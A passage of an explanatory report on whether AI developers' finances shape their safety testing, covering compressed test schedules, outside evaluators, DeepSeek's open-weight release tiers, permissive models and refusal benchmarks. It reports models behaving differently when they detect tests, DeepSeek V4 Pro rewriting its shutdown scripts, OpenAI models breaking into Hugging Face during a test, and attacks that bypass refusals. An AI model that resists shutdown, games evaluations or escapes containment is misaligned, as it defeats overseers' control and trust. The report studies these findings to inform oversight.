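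*Ethical AI Development* (Bessen, Impink and Seamans, 2022), a survey of AI startups, comes closest to measuring the effect of money. Of the startups surveyed, 58 per cent had adopted a set of ethical principles. Those that had raised money beyond a seed round were more likely to have done so, which fits the idea that poorer companies do less. But companies that have raised several rounds are also older and larger, and their investors may have asked for a policy.

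Startups were also more likely to have principles if they shared data with large technology firms or had dealt with privacy regulation. In *The Cost of Ethical AI Development for AI Startups*, Bessen and colleagues linked both to costly steps such as discarding training data or turning down customers. A demanding partner or regulator may therefore matter as much as cash reserves. Impink's later presentation, *AI Startups and Ethics* (2024), nevertheless stressed that such steps are expensive and that startups have no spare resources to pay for them.

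Later research has not settled the question. *Understanding Ethical Practices in AI* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Wörsdörfer, 2025) surveyed 414 people in AI development jobs across 43 countries, but it mainly compared roles and regions. To answer the question, a survey would need to ask developers how many months of cash they had and how many weeks they tested their last model.

### Where a release schedule loses time

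Most testing happens late, because some of it requires the finished model. If training overruns and the release date doesn't change, less time is left for testing.

Suppose a company plans twelve weeks between the end of training and the release. Training then finishes eight weeks late, and the company has already told investors when the model will come out. It might divide the remaining four weeks like this:

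| Step | Planned weeks | Weeks left | What the company may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | 1 | 1 | Little that these tests could have found |
| Probing by experts and attackers | 4 | 1 | Weaknesses that take patience to find |
| Trials with people, and long tasks for the model | 3 | 0 | Whether the model really helps a novice |
| Further training to fix faults | 2 | 1 | Faults with no quick fix |
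| Retesting | 1 | 0 | Whether the fixes worked or caused new faults |
| Writing up and deciding | 1 | 1 | Nothing, if the evidence is good |

The company can still truthfully say that it tested its model. It keeps the automated tests, which are cheap and produce a publishable score, but drops the trials with people, which show most directly how much help the model gives. It also skips the retest, so the model it releases differs from the one it tested.

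When Concordia AI adapted its attacks to get past DeepSeek V4 Pro's refusals, the model's safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. A developer that ran only a quick round of standard tests would have missed this drop.

Short testing periods also make rare failures easy to miss. Suppose testers can make 100 long runs a day before they reach their usage limit, and the model does something dangerous in one run out of 1,000. In three days they make 300 runs and have a 26 per cent chance of seeing the failure at least once. In thirty days they make 3,000 runs, and the chance rises to 95 per cent.

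Bengio and colleagues found that models increasingly detect when they are being tested, so a model can score well because it behaves better under test. Concordia AI checked its test logs for this and found that V4 Pro often identified some well-known tests, including one on resisting shutdown. Reading logs is slow, and a company in a hurry can easily skip it.

The best recent evidence of shortened testing concerns the leading laboratories. Outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time with new models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model and quickly used up their allowance. OpenAI and its main rivals can afford a tester's computing bill of tens of thousands of dollars, so competition and the fact that testers work by invitation are better explanations than lack of money. Lawrence Chan, a former METR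 researcher, said testers had to stay on good terms with the companies.

Rich companies can afford to delay training when they choose to, though money alone won't ensure careful testing if they also hurry their testers. Liu (刘, 2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reported that OpenAI had paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic had moved the start of training for its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 for similar reasons. A company with seven months of cash would use more than a quarter of it during a two-month pause, unless it could cut its spending.

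Developers can save time by testing during training. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing company Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should do this anyway, since a capable model could cause harm before its release. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Developers therefore need a secure place to run dangerous tests, which is another expense that is no lower for a small company. Early tests can't show what a model will learn later in training, so they reduce the testing needed at the end but don't replace it.

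### Buying and sharing safety work

A smaller developer does not have to create all of its safety tests itself. Startups typically use existing payment networks instead of building their own, and there is no obvious reason why each should invent its own test for chemical weapons knowledge.

Small safety teams can use free test suites. The UK's AI Security Institute publishes Inspect, a tool for running tests, and researchers have published WMDP, more than 3,600 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help with biological, chemical and cyber attacks. A single engineer can run these in days. Multiple-choice questions measure what a model knows, but not whether it can guide a novice through a laboratory procedure. Developers may also have trained their models on public questions, deliberately or by accident. Amin Karbasi of Cisco raised that possibility with Axios, and Cisco built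 its own benchmark because the existing ones could not measure its new security models properly.

Companies that build on somebody else's model can rely partly on the supplier's safeguards. If a startup sends its customers' requests to OpenAI's servers, OpenAI can filter and monitor them. A startup that downloads open weights gets whatever refusals the developer trained into the model, but not the filters, or guardrails, that ran on the developer's servers. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro rewrote the scripts meant to shut it down in 40 per cent of relevant tests without guardrails and 12 per cent with them. Both figures are uncertain because the model often recognised this kind of test.

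The startup can add its own filters, and some are free, such as Meta's Llama Guard. Someone still has to set them up, check that they work with the adapted model and deal with what they catch. If the startup publishes the adapted model's weights, users can run it without the filters.

#### Outside evaluators

A specialist testing company can spread its fixed costs over many clients. Ten unpublished software flaws at $75,000 each cost $750,000, or $150,000 per client if five clients share them. The tester can't reuse the flaws for years, because keeping a serious flaw secret leaves the software's users exposed, and the flaw loses its value as a test once the software's maker publishes a fix.

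DeepSeek paid Concordia AI for the assessment, but the terms limited DeepSeek's influence over the result. Concordia AI designed and ran the tests and interpreted the results. The two companies agreed the fee in advance, and DeepSeek gave up any right to review or block the findings. Those findings include the shutdown result, which DeepSeek probably did not welcome. Fixed terms reduce the pressure to report favorable findings but don't remove it, because a tester still wants to be hired again.

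Concordia AI's assessment was limited to sending requests to the model and reading its answers, with no access to its inner workings or training. Concordia AI also did not publish its results until late November, about fifteen weeks after the August date in the model's name. *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (Stan, 2026) points out that users could already download and change the weights by then. The results could help the next release and warn users of this one, but DeepSeek could not recall it. By contrast, Tencent, a far larger Chinese company, had two firms test its Hy4 model before release.

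Good testers are also scarce. If even the leading laboratories give them too little time, a startup that asks for a full assessment in two weeks may find no one available, or may get a quick assessment that gives investors too much confidence.

#### Government testing

Government institutes can test a model without charging the developer, and they don't depend on the developer for their next contract. In the US and Britain, they have concentrated on the most capable models, usually by agreement with the companies. This is a reasonable use of a small staff, but smaller developers can't count on having their models tested.

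Governments can also test open weights without permission, since anyone can download them. The US standards agency NIST evaluated DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026, the month after its first release. A government can use such a test to warn the public about a model, but it comes too late to stop the release. To help smaller developers, a government would have to offer testing before release and finish it quickly enough that a company with little cash could wait for the results.

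Even with all this help, a developer needs someone who can choose suitable tests, understand the results and persuade the chief executive to delay a release. Outside help can let a company run a much smaller safety team, but if none of its own staff can act on a bad result, it is likely to waste the money, as OceanGate did with its hull sensors.

### DeepSeek's policy on publishing weights

Outside the leading American laboratories, DeepSeek has set up formal checks. In 2025, according to DIGITIMES, it had reportedly tested its models for extreme risks without disclosing what it examined or when. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave it a failing grade. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy for managing the most serious risks.

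Cheng (程, 2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, described the policy in detail. DeepSeek looks at cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In each area, it asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk enough. It then compares the model with other companies' models and assigns it to one of three tiers:

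| Tier | How the model compares | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety checks |
| L2 | Equal to or above that model, but below the leading closed ones | An analysis of how close the model comes to unacceptable danger, safeguards that preferably still work after release, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
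| L3 | Equal to or above the leading closed models | Committee approval, and an analysis showing a safety margin that the company has recorded internally |

DeepSeek decides separately whether to offer a model online and whether to publish its weights. It could therefore sell access to a model through its own servers, with guardrails, while keeping the weights private. The company says it will hold back any release whose remaining risk it considers unacceptable.

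Comparing a model with its rivals is cheaper than working out how dangerous it is in absolute terms, so this approach appeals to a company with limited resources. There is also a good argument for it, since publishing a model probably adds little risk if anyone can already download a more dangerous one.

The limit rises whenever a competitor publishes a stronger open-weight model. Suppose the best one scores 60 on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, so DeepSeek can publish a model that scores 59 under L1. If a careless rival then publishes one that scores 80, DeepSeek can publish a model that scores 79 under L1, even though a model with that score is no safer than before. DeepSeek's standard checks might still catch the problem, and the company promises to estimate both the risk a model adds by itself and its cumulative contribution. But the committee's approval, DeepSeek's strongest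 formal safeguard, applies only from L2 upwards.

Concordia AI found that the dangerous abilities of V4 Pro's August version were below those of the strongest open-weight models in all five areas it tested. Under the new policy, DeepSeek could probably have placed that version in L1 and published it without the committee's approval, despite the shutdown result. DeepSeek might have chosen a higher tier if it had given enough weight to the model's behaviour as well as its abilities.

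The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, model development, product and operations. It can also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reported that DeepSeek also separates the teams that test models from those that release them. This keeps engineers from judging their own work, but it requires staff. A seven-member committee would have occupied nearly a quarter of Arcee's 30 staff, though only part-time.

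Outsiders will find it hard to check whether DeepSeek keeps to the policy. The policy relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, and according to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek hasn't promised to publish the full safety-margin analysis for its most capable models. With each model, it will publish a document that lists the risks it tested for, summarises the results and explains the release. Liu doubts that companies will enforce their own rules when safety conflicts with profit.

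DeepSeek is also a poor guide to what a company about to run out of money would do. A hedge fund, High-Flyer, financed its early work, and Yicai, Liu's newspaper, asked in a November headline whether DeepSeek had closed a funding round of about 100 billion yuan (roughly $14 billion). A company with that much money could pay for the programme in the table above for more than 2,000 years. DeepSeek would find it harder to keep a strong model's weights private when a competitor has just published its own.

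## Less restricted models as a selling point

While DeepSeek has been adding checks to its releases, some other developers advertise how little their models refuse. This is one of the few ways for a smaller developer to stand out without matching the leading laboratories on ability. Training a better model takes a great deal of computing power, but a company can make a more permissive one without it, by adapting somebody else's open-weight model or spending less on safety training for its own.

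Larger companies leave room for less restricted models. *User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) studied votes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena), a website where visitors compare two models' answers to the same request. Proprietary models gave better answers but refused more often, which let weaker open models compete for risky requests.

Suppose the stronger of two models wins 80 per cent of votes on the requests it answers, but refuses 5 per cent of all requests. The weaker model answers those and wins 90 per cent of the votes on them, which raises its overall share from 20 per cent to 23.5. The gain is small, but people who mostly make requests the stronger model refuses would prefer the weaker one nearly every time, and a small company can survive with few customers.

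Permissive models also attract publicity. Journalists write about chatbots that answer questions that ChatGPT won't, and potential customers learn about them even from disapproving articles.

Kireyev and Vitorino estimated that forcing every model to follow the same moderation policy could strengthen the proprietary companies' hold on the market. That is a real drawback of regulation, but a rule covering only help with weapons would presumably affect competition much less, since few customers want such help.

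### What "less restricted" can mean

Companies sell at least three different things under this label, and they differ enormously in how dangerous they are.

Some startups promise fewer mistaken refusals. A model might refuse to explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program, for instance, because the request sounds violent. Fixing this makes the model more useful without making it more dangerous.

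Others offer sexual or political content that larger companies restrict. This can do serious harm, as the allegations against Character.AI show, and sexual images of real people harm the people depicted. But an erotic story or a rude joke about a president can't cause a catastrophe. The large companies may well be too restrictive on politics. *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, found that leading American and Chinese models were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression.

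Finally, a model may help with dangerous acts, such as making a weapon or breaking into a computer system. Only this behavior directly affects the risk of catastrophe, and only if the model is capable enough for its help to matter.

A company that sells a less restricted model can't always loosen one restriction without loosening others, since training that makes a model more willing to write erotica may also make it more willing to discuss explosives.

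### What a refusal costs a company

People dislike refusals, at least when they are comparing answers. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analysed almost 50,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and used them to train a classifier that separated ethical refusals from technical ones, such as a model saying it has no access to current news.

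| Type of answer | Wins overall | Wins against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36% | – |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 4% |

(Ordinary answers win less than half the time because voters can also declare a tie.)

Voters penalised refusals less when the request was clearly sensitive, such as one involving something illegal, and when the refusal was detailed and addressed the request. The votes are therefore a stronger reason to fix mistaken refusals than to help criminals. The voters were also visitors to a free testing site, who may not behave like paying customers.

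Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured whether people sent another message after a model refused a request. A language model's output is partly random, so the same model may refuse a request on one occasion and answer a nearly identical one on another. Kireyev compared such cases in the logs of 15 models, looking only at requests with some sign of risk. In seven of the 13 combinations of model and dataset with enough data for a precise estimate, a refusal cut the chance of another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

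The original GPT-4 of March 2023 had the largest drop. The estimated drop for the later GPT-4.1 mini was only 0.2 points, with a margin of error of about half a point either way. These models are all old now, and the study didn't measure whether people cancelled their accounts.

How much refusals hurt a business depends mostly on how often its users encounter them. If each refusal loses the business 10 points, a homework helper that refuses one conversation in 200 loses an average of 0.05 points per conversation, while a companion chatbot that refuses one in five loses two. The pressure to refuse less is therefore strongest on companies whose users often ask for risky things, which is also where refusals are most needed.

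Companies have less drastic ways to reduce users' frustration than dropping refusals altogether. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to judge 3,840 pairs of requests and responses. Giving general information without usable details cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. People's reasons for wanting the information made almost no difference to how they felt.

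*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) reports that explanations also raised average satisfaction with infrequent refusals, from 1.23 to 1.91. The study concerned models that couldn't answer, not models that objected to the request. More worryingly, people rated made-up answers above refusals, so a company that follows satisfaction scores may end up with a more permissive and less truthful model.

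### How many people want it

The best public figures on model use come from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to hundreds of models. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 trillion tokens of its traffic. Role-play, meaning interactive fiction and conversations with invented characters, made up about 52 per cent of the tokens that open-weight models handled in mid-2025. Programming came second, with 15 to 20 per cent.

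They suggest that people choose open models for role-play partly because those models have looser content filters. This is plausible, but they couldn't read the conversations and relied on an automatic classifier that looked at the first 1,000 characters of a small sample of requests. Proprietary models still handled 42 per cent of role-play late in the year, down from roughly 70 per cent in May, so the stricter companies accepted plenty of it.

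Most role-play isn't sexual. Across all models, the classifier put nearly 60 per cent of it under role-playing games and 15.4 per cent under adult content. If open-weight models had the same mix, adult role-play would be about 8 per cent of their traffic (15.4 per cent of the 52 per cent that is role-play). That would be a substantial market for a small company, though far smaller than the headline 52 per cent.

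Role-play's share has probably fallen since. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human involvement, sent 79 per cent of tokens in November 2026, up from 19 per cent the previous December. But total traffic rose from 5.4 trillion tokens a week to 250 trillion over the same period, so traffic from other sources grew twelvefold, from about 4.4 trillion to 52.5 trillion. The amount of role-play may therefore have grown too.

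The general popularity of open-weight models is weak evidence that customers want permissive models. Kitson (2026), in *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*, reported that open-weight models processed 56 per cent of tokens in August 2026 on a similar service run by the web company Vercel. The average price per token fell by 23.2 per cent, and Kitson's explanation is that customers increasingly consider value for money.

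Demand for dangerous help looks small. To build a safety test for agents, Arena went through 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests that a model ought to refuse, according to *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技. That is about one in 245, but it isn't a proper estimate of how common such requests are, because Arena was assembling a test and may have passed over many others. Some of the people asking were also probably just curious.

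If the market for help with attacks is this small, few companies have a commercial reason to offer it deliberately. The more likely danger is that a company loosens its model's restrictions to attract customers for erotica or uncensored conversation and doesn't check what other requests the model will now answer.

### Four products and what their makers measured

Mistral, a French startup, released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023. It published the weights under a permissive licence, along with a chat version that it called a quick demonstration. Mistral said the chat version had no moderation mechanism and that it hoped to work with the community on guardrails. Outside researchers soon showed that the chat version would answer violent and criminal requests.

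Mistral's technical report, published that October, described a test in which the model declined all 175 harmful prompts when the user added a recommended safety instruction, but anyone who wanted a harmful answer could leave the instruction out.

The company was not short of money, having raised €105 million in June 2023, when it was only weeks old, and another €385 million that December. Releasing a chatbot without moderation evidently didn't deter its investors. The model was too weak by later standards to help much with a catastrophe, so its release matters more as a precedent than for any harm it could have done.

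In February 2025, the AI search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had trained to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors. The training corrected a real fault, since Chinese models refuse political questions more often than models from elsewhere. Perplexity tested the new version on more than 1,000 questions and reported that it no longer avoided these subjects and that its mathematics and reasoning scores had barely changed. The tests didn't measure whether the model had become more willing to help with anything dangerous. The patriotic name brought Perplexity a good deal of attention for a modest amount of work. Investors had valued the company at $9 billion two months before the release.

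Venice, which opened in 2024, has built its whole business on permissiveness. It sells access to open-weight models through a service it advertises as private and uncensored, and says it doesn't store conversations on its servers. Wanting privacy is reasonable, but a company that keeps no record of conversations can't review them later for signs of misuse. Venice's founder, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Erik Voorhees, reportedly funded it himself at first. In January 2025 it issued a crypto token that gives holders a share of its computing capacity. Because Venice started without venture investors, they are very unlikely to have pushed it to offer uncensored models.

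#### Hermes 4 and RefusalBench

Nous Research went furthest in quantifying permissiveness. The American startup raised $50 million in April 2025, in a round led by the crypto investor Paradigm, and released its Hermes 4 models that August. The largest builds on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B.

The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) introduces RefusalBench, a set of 166 handwritten prompts in 32 categories that frontier models usually refuse. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether each response was a refusal. A model scores higher for refusing less, except in three categories where Nous rewarded refusals: harm to minors, exploitation and human trafficking, and suicide or self-harm. These are some of the average scores over five runs:

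| Model | RefusalBench score |
|---|---|
| Hermes 4, with reasoning | 57.1 |
| Grok 4 | 51.3 |
| Hermes 4, without reasoning | 43.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 28.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 15.4 |
| GPT-5 | 11.3 |

Hermes 4 scored more than twice as high as the Llama model. But outside the three exceptions, the benchmark gives the same credit for answering a harmless question as for answering a dangerous one. A customer who sees the score of 57.1 can't tell how much of it comes from correcting mistaken refusals and how much from helping with things a model should decline. Nous also wrote the test and chose which refusals counted as good.

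None of these four companies seems to have been close to running out of money when it released its product. Some of their founders believe that models should obey their users. The cases show that permissiveness can be a business strategy, but they are poor evidence that a shortage of money leads companies to adopt it.

### Scoring refusals and answers together

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced a Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 1, 2026). The company gives each model harmful requests and harmless requests of the same type. It then combines the share of harmful requests that the model refuses with the share of harmless ones that it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals. Including harmless requests is meant to prevent a model from getting the top score by refusing everything.

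For illustration, suppose that refusals count twice as much as answers in a simple weighted average (these weights are invented):

- A model that refuses everything: (2 × 100 + 0) ÷ 3 = 67
- A model that answers everything: (2 × 0 + 100) ÷ 3 = 33
- A model that refuses 95 per cent of harmful requests and answers 90 per cent of harmless ones: (2 × 95 + 90) ÷ 3 = 93

The model that answers everything would easily beat the other two on RefusalBench, but it comes last on an index like this. A company can improve its score on the index by removing mistaken refusals, but only if it keeps the justified ones.

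The Safety Index draws on five evaluations. Four adapt public tests, including CyberSecEval (cyberattacks) and OR-Bench (excessive refusal). Artificial Analysis wrote the fifth to test whether common tricks can get around a model's refusals. For now the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. It leaves out bias, manipulation and political preference, where people disagree about the right answer. A model therefore loses no points for being rude or partisan.

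Artificial Analysis tested proprietary models through their makers' own services, and open-weight models on local computers without any separate safety filter. If a startup puts good filters around an open model, the model's score will understate the safety of the startup's product. But the method is a fair test of the published weights, because anyone can run them without the filters.

Older results suggest that a developer can have both few mistaken refusals and many justified ones. The Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) gives scores from 0 to 1 on several tests. HarmBench checks whether models refuse harmful requests. XSTest concentrates on mistaken refusals:

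| Model | XSTest | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.95 | 0.47 |
| Grok 4 | 0.97 | 0.40 |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 did equally well on XSTest, although GPT-5 was far better at refusing harmful requests. The scores give no sign that Grok's permissiveness led to fewer mistaken refusals, but XSTest has become too easy to settle the question. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* lists the test as saturated, meaning that most models now score near the top, and notes that it also includes unsafe requests that a model should refuse. A harder test might show a trade-off.

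Chat tests can also miss what an agent does. In its agent test, Arena gave each of 15 open-weight models the 735 requests five times in a sealed-off computer environment. The requests covered cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy. The models complied in about 15 per cent of runs, 凤凰网科技 reported. The rate was 3.6 per cent for Inkling 2 Small, from the American startup Thinking Machines, 8.4 per cent for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 44.2 per cent for M3.1 Flash, from the Chinese company MiniMax.

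Someone who gets a refusal can ask again. Over five attempts, the average chance that a model complied at least once rose to 28.8 per cent, and for M3.1 Flash it was 68.3 per cent. Models that began by using a tool complied in 26.9 per cent of cases, compared with 2.1 per cent for those that began with a written reply. Some models refused only after taking a step towards the task, so a test based only on the final message would overstate their safety.

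These results show that a company can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse most dangerous requests, as Thinking Machines did, but they don't show that MiniMax set out to sell help with fraud.

### Large companies sell permissive models too

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, introduced its chatbot Grok in November 2023 with a promise that it would answer "spicy" questions that most other systems reject. In 2025 it added a "spicy" mode to its image and video generator. Around the end of that year, people used Grok to make sexualised images of real women and children, and regulators in several countries began investigations. xAI announced a $20 billion funding round in January 2026, while the scandal was still going on.

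Grok's permissiveness extended beyond sexual content. *Stanford's HELM AIR Benchmark* (Future of Life Institute, 2025) gives Grok 4 a score of 0.40 on a wider set of risks, the lowest of eight companies' models, compared with 0.93 for GPT-5 and 0.48 for DeepSeek R1. The gap persisted in newer models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reported that testers broke the safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each but failed to break those of two rival models.

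OpenAI has moved more cautiously in the same direction. In October 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that ChatGPT would allow erotica for age-verified adults starting that December, but the company missed the date. The plan didn't involve relaxing ChatGPT's refusals on weapons. A large company can afford to check ages and test each kind of refusal separately, but a startup that wants the same customers may skip both.

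xAI had billions of dollars and still chose to compete this way. It was also a late entrant trying to take users from ChatGPT, so being behind may explain its choice better than being poor. A founder's opinions matter too, and Musk had complained for years that other companies' chatbots were too politically correct.

### What business customers pay for

A company that sells to other businesses has reasons to make its model less permissive, because its customers put their own names on what the model writes. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot gave him wrong information about fares. A bank or a hospital has more to lose from such a mistake than an airline does.

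Spending on OpenRouter fits this. Aubakirova and colleagues found that people paid above the median price for work in finance and health but paid little for role-play. They attribute the higher prices to the need for accuracy. Anthropic's models took more than 60 per cent of spending on programming for most of the period they studied, although Claude was among the stricter models on RefusalBench. Programmers presumably chose Claude because it wrote good code, and its refusals didn't drive them away.

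Mistral later changed its approach as it sought corporate and government customers. In November 2024, a little over a year after releasing a chatbot with no moderation, it began selling a moderation service, and some of its customers evidently wanted restrictions enough to pay for them. The Future of Life Institute still ranked Mistral last on safety among the companies it graded in July 2026.

Buyers are also getting better information. Artificial Analysis launched its index alongside a list of risks for businesses, which it drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft. The list's supporters include Cisco, the security company CrowdStrike and, perhaps surprisingly, Nous Research. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how well 54 models' safeguards resist attempts to get help with chemical and biological weapons. A purchasing department can require a minimum score in a contract without employing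 anyone who could run the tests. If buyers did this, testing would help a startup raise money.

Companies that a startup depends on can also pressure it. In May 2025 Civitai, a website for sharing AI image models, lost its card payment processor because the site allowed sexually explicit content. Losing card payments could put a company with a few months of cash out of business.

But most of this pressure concerns embarrassment and legal trouble. A retailer wants a chatbot that won't insult shoppers or invent a refund policy. It may never check whether the model could help someone grow a virus, because its shoppers won't request that. It can also put its own filter around a permissive model, but the filter protects only the retailer. Some businesses want fewer refusals. A firm that tests its clients' computer security, for example, needs a model that will write attack code. A developer can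 serve that firm by checking who the customer is instead of removing the restriction for everyone.

A small company that wants corporate contracts has a financial reason to make its model refuse dangerous requests. Companies that sell mainly to individuals feel little of this pressure, and one that depends on subscriptions from people who dislike refusals has a financial reason to let its model answer such requests. Two companies with these different customers can have opposite incentives even if they would run out of money at the same time.

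## Whether poorer developers behave worse than richer ones

If a shortage of money weakens safety work, poorer developers should do worse than richer ones in outside comparisons of safety. Several organisations made such comparisons in 2025 and 2026. These test the claim only roughly, because none was designed to study money and most of the developers they cover are well funded.

### Grades from the Future of Life Institute

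The broadest comparison is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks, collected evidence on nine companies until June 3, 2026. It sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains, ranging from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblower protection. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the domains they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

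| Company | Score | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | Raised $30 billion in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | Announced $110 billion of new investment in February 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | Its parent planned at least $175 billion of capital spending for 2026 |
| Meta | 1.32 | Planned at least $115 billion of capital spending for 2026 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | Raised about $560 million by listing in Hong Kong in January 2026 |
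| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | Its parent pledged about $53 billion over three years for cloud computing and AI |
| xAI | 0.65 | Raised $20 billion in January 2026 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | A hedge fund paid for its early work and did not publish the amount |
| Mistral | 0.33 | Raised €1.7 billion in September 2025 |

(A funding round is not the same thing as a spending plan, and private companies rarely publish their cash balances. The amounts only separate the very rich from the rest.)

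Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral appear to have had the least money. Their scores average 0.56, compared with 1.63 for the other six companies. Of the 84 possible groups of three companies, only 3 (about 4 per cent) have an average that low, so chance is not a very convincing explanation.

Location fits the scores better than wealth does. The three poorer companies are all based outside the United States, and so is Alibaba, which is rich but scored only 0.87. Among these four companies, the gap between rich and poor shrinks from 1.07 points to 0.31, and Z.ai scored slightly higher than Alibaba. However, xAI also failed, although it is American and had just raised $20 billion. Nine companies are too few to separate the effects of money and location.

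"Poor" is also an imprecise description of the Chinese startups. In written testimony to a US congressional committee, Kyle Chan said that they have far less access to capital than their American competitors and that US export controls limit the chips they can use. A company in that position might have money and still be unable to buy the computing power to test its models thoroughly.

#### Who answered the survey

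Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered the institute's 35-question survey, and they also have the five highest scores. xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer.

Answering the survey is one of ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. If all ten counted equally, it would add at most 0.07 points to a company's overall score, which would lift Alibaba above Z.ai but change little else. The indirect effect is probably larger, because a developer with decent arrangements that it neither published nor described in the survey got no credit for them. Sixteen of the questions concern whistleblowing, and others cover outside testing and companies' internal use of models. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

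A small company might skip a long survey to save staff time, but Alibaba and xAI could easily have spared somebody to fill it in.

#### Where the gap is widest

In the governance domain, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral all got an F, largely because reviewers had so little published material to assess. The current harms domain depends less on company documents because it covers reported incidents and tests of actual models, including the Stanford refusal scores described earlier. There, Z.ai got a C-, the same as Alibaba and better than Meta (D-) or xAI (F), while DeepSeek got a D- and Mistral another F. So for Z.ai at least, part of the gap in overall scores seems to come from how little it has published.

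But the three companies also got an F for risk assessment, which covers the testing a developer has done. Alibaba got the same grade, and xAI got a D-. This domain comes closest to measuring the safety work that a company with little money might cut. Its grades give the claim some support, although unpublished tests would not have counted here either.

The richest companies also have safety gaps. None of the nine had run trials with people to measure how much its main model would help someone cause harm. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases making a pause depend on what competitors do. These four companies scored highest, and a lack of money is very unlikely to have forced all of them to do this.

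The index also leaves out the companies that would best test the claim. The institute chooses developers mainly by how capable their models are, so it does not grade a company like Character.AI with seven months of cash left. Even Mistral, which ranks last, is richer than most startups.

### What companies publish

Comparing developers within one country removes most of the differences in national law. In October 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis compared nine leading Chinese developers. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, the firm reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and September 15, 2026. It could match a published safety result to a specific model in 31 cases, and only nine of those results were available by launch day.

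The startups in the SemiAnalysis count did better than the large companies:

| Developers | Releases | With a published safety result | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai, MiniMax, StepFun | 317 | 20 | 6.3% |
| Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu | 540 | 11 | 2.0% |

This is the opposite of what the claim predicts, but the percentages are a poor way to rank companies because almost anything can count as a "release". A company that publishes a model in 20 sizes and reports tests only on the largest would score 5 per cent, while one that publishes a single model and reports the same tests would score 100 per cent for the same work. Large Chinese firms, especially Alibaba, tend to release many versions of each model.

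Removing minor variants would make the two percentages equal if such variants made up about two-thirds of the large firms' releases and none of the startups'. That share would be high, but not impossible. Counting results per company avoids the problem. The average startup has four and the average large firm has just under three, a much smaller difference that one unusually open startup could entirely account for.

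The count also misses safety testing that developers didn't disclose. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 of the models, but some of their developers certainly assessed them privately, because Chinese law requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to assess the chatbots' safety and register with the regulator. The companies don't have to publish those assessments. Many of the older models in the count were also too weak to need tests for catastrophic risks.

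*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies from several countries out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, including training data, computing power, risks and how people use them. IBM came first with 95. Writer and AI21 Labs, two startups that had each raised a few hundred million dollars, followed with 72 and 66, well ahead of Anthropic (46) and OpenAI (35). xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney tied for last with 14 each.

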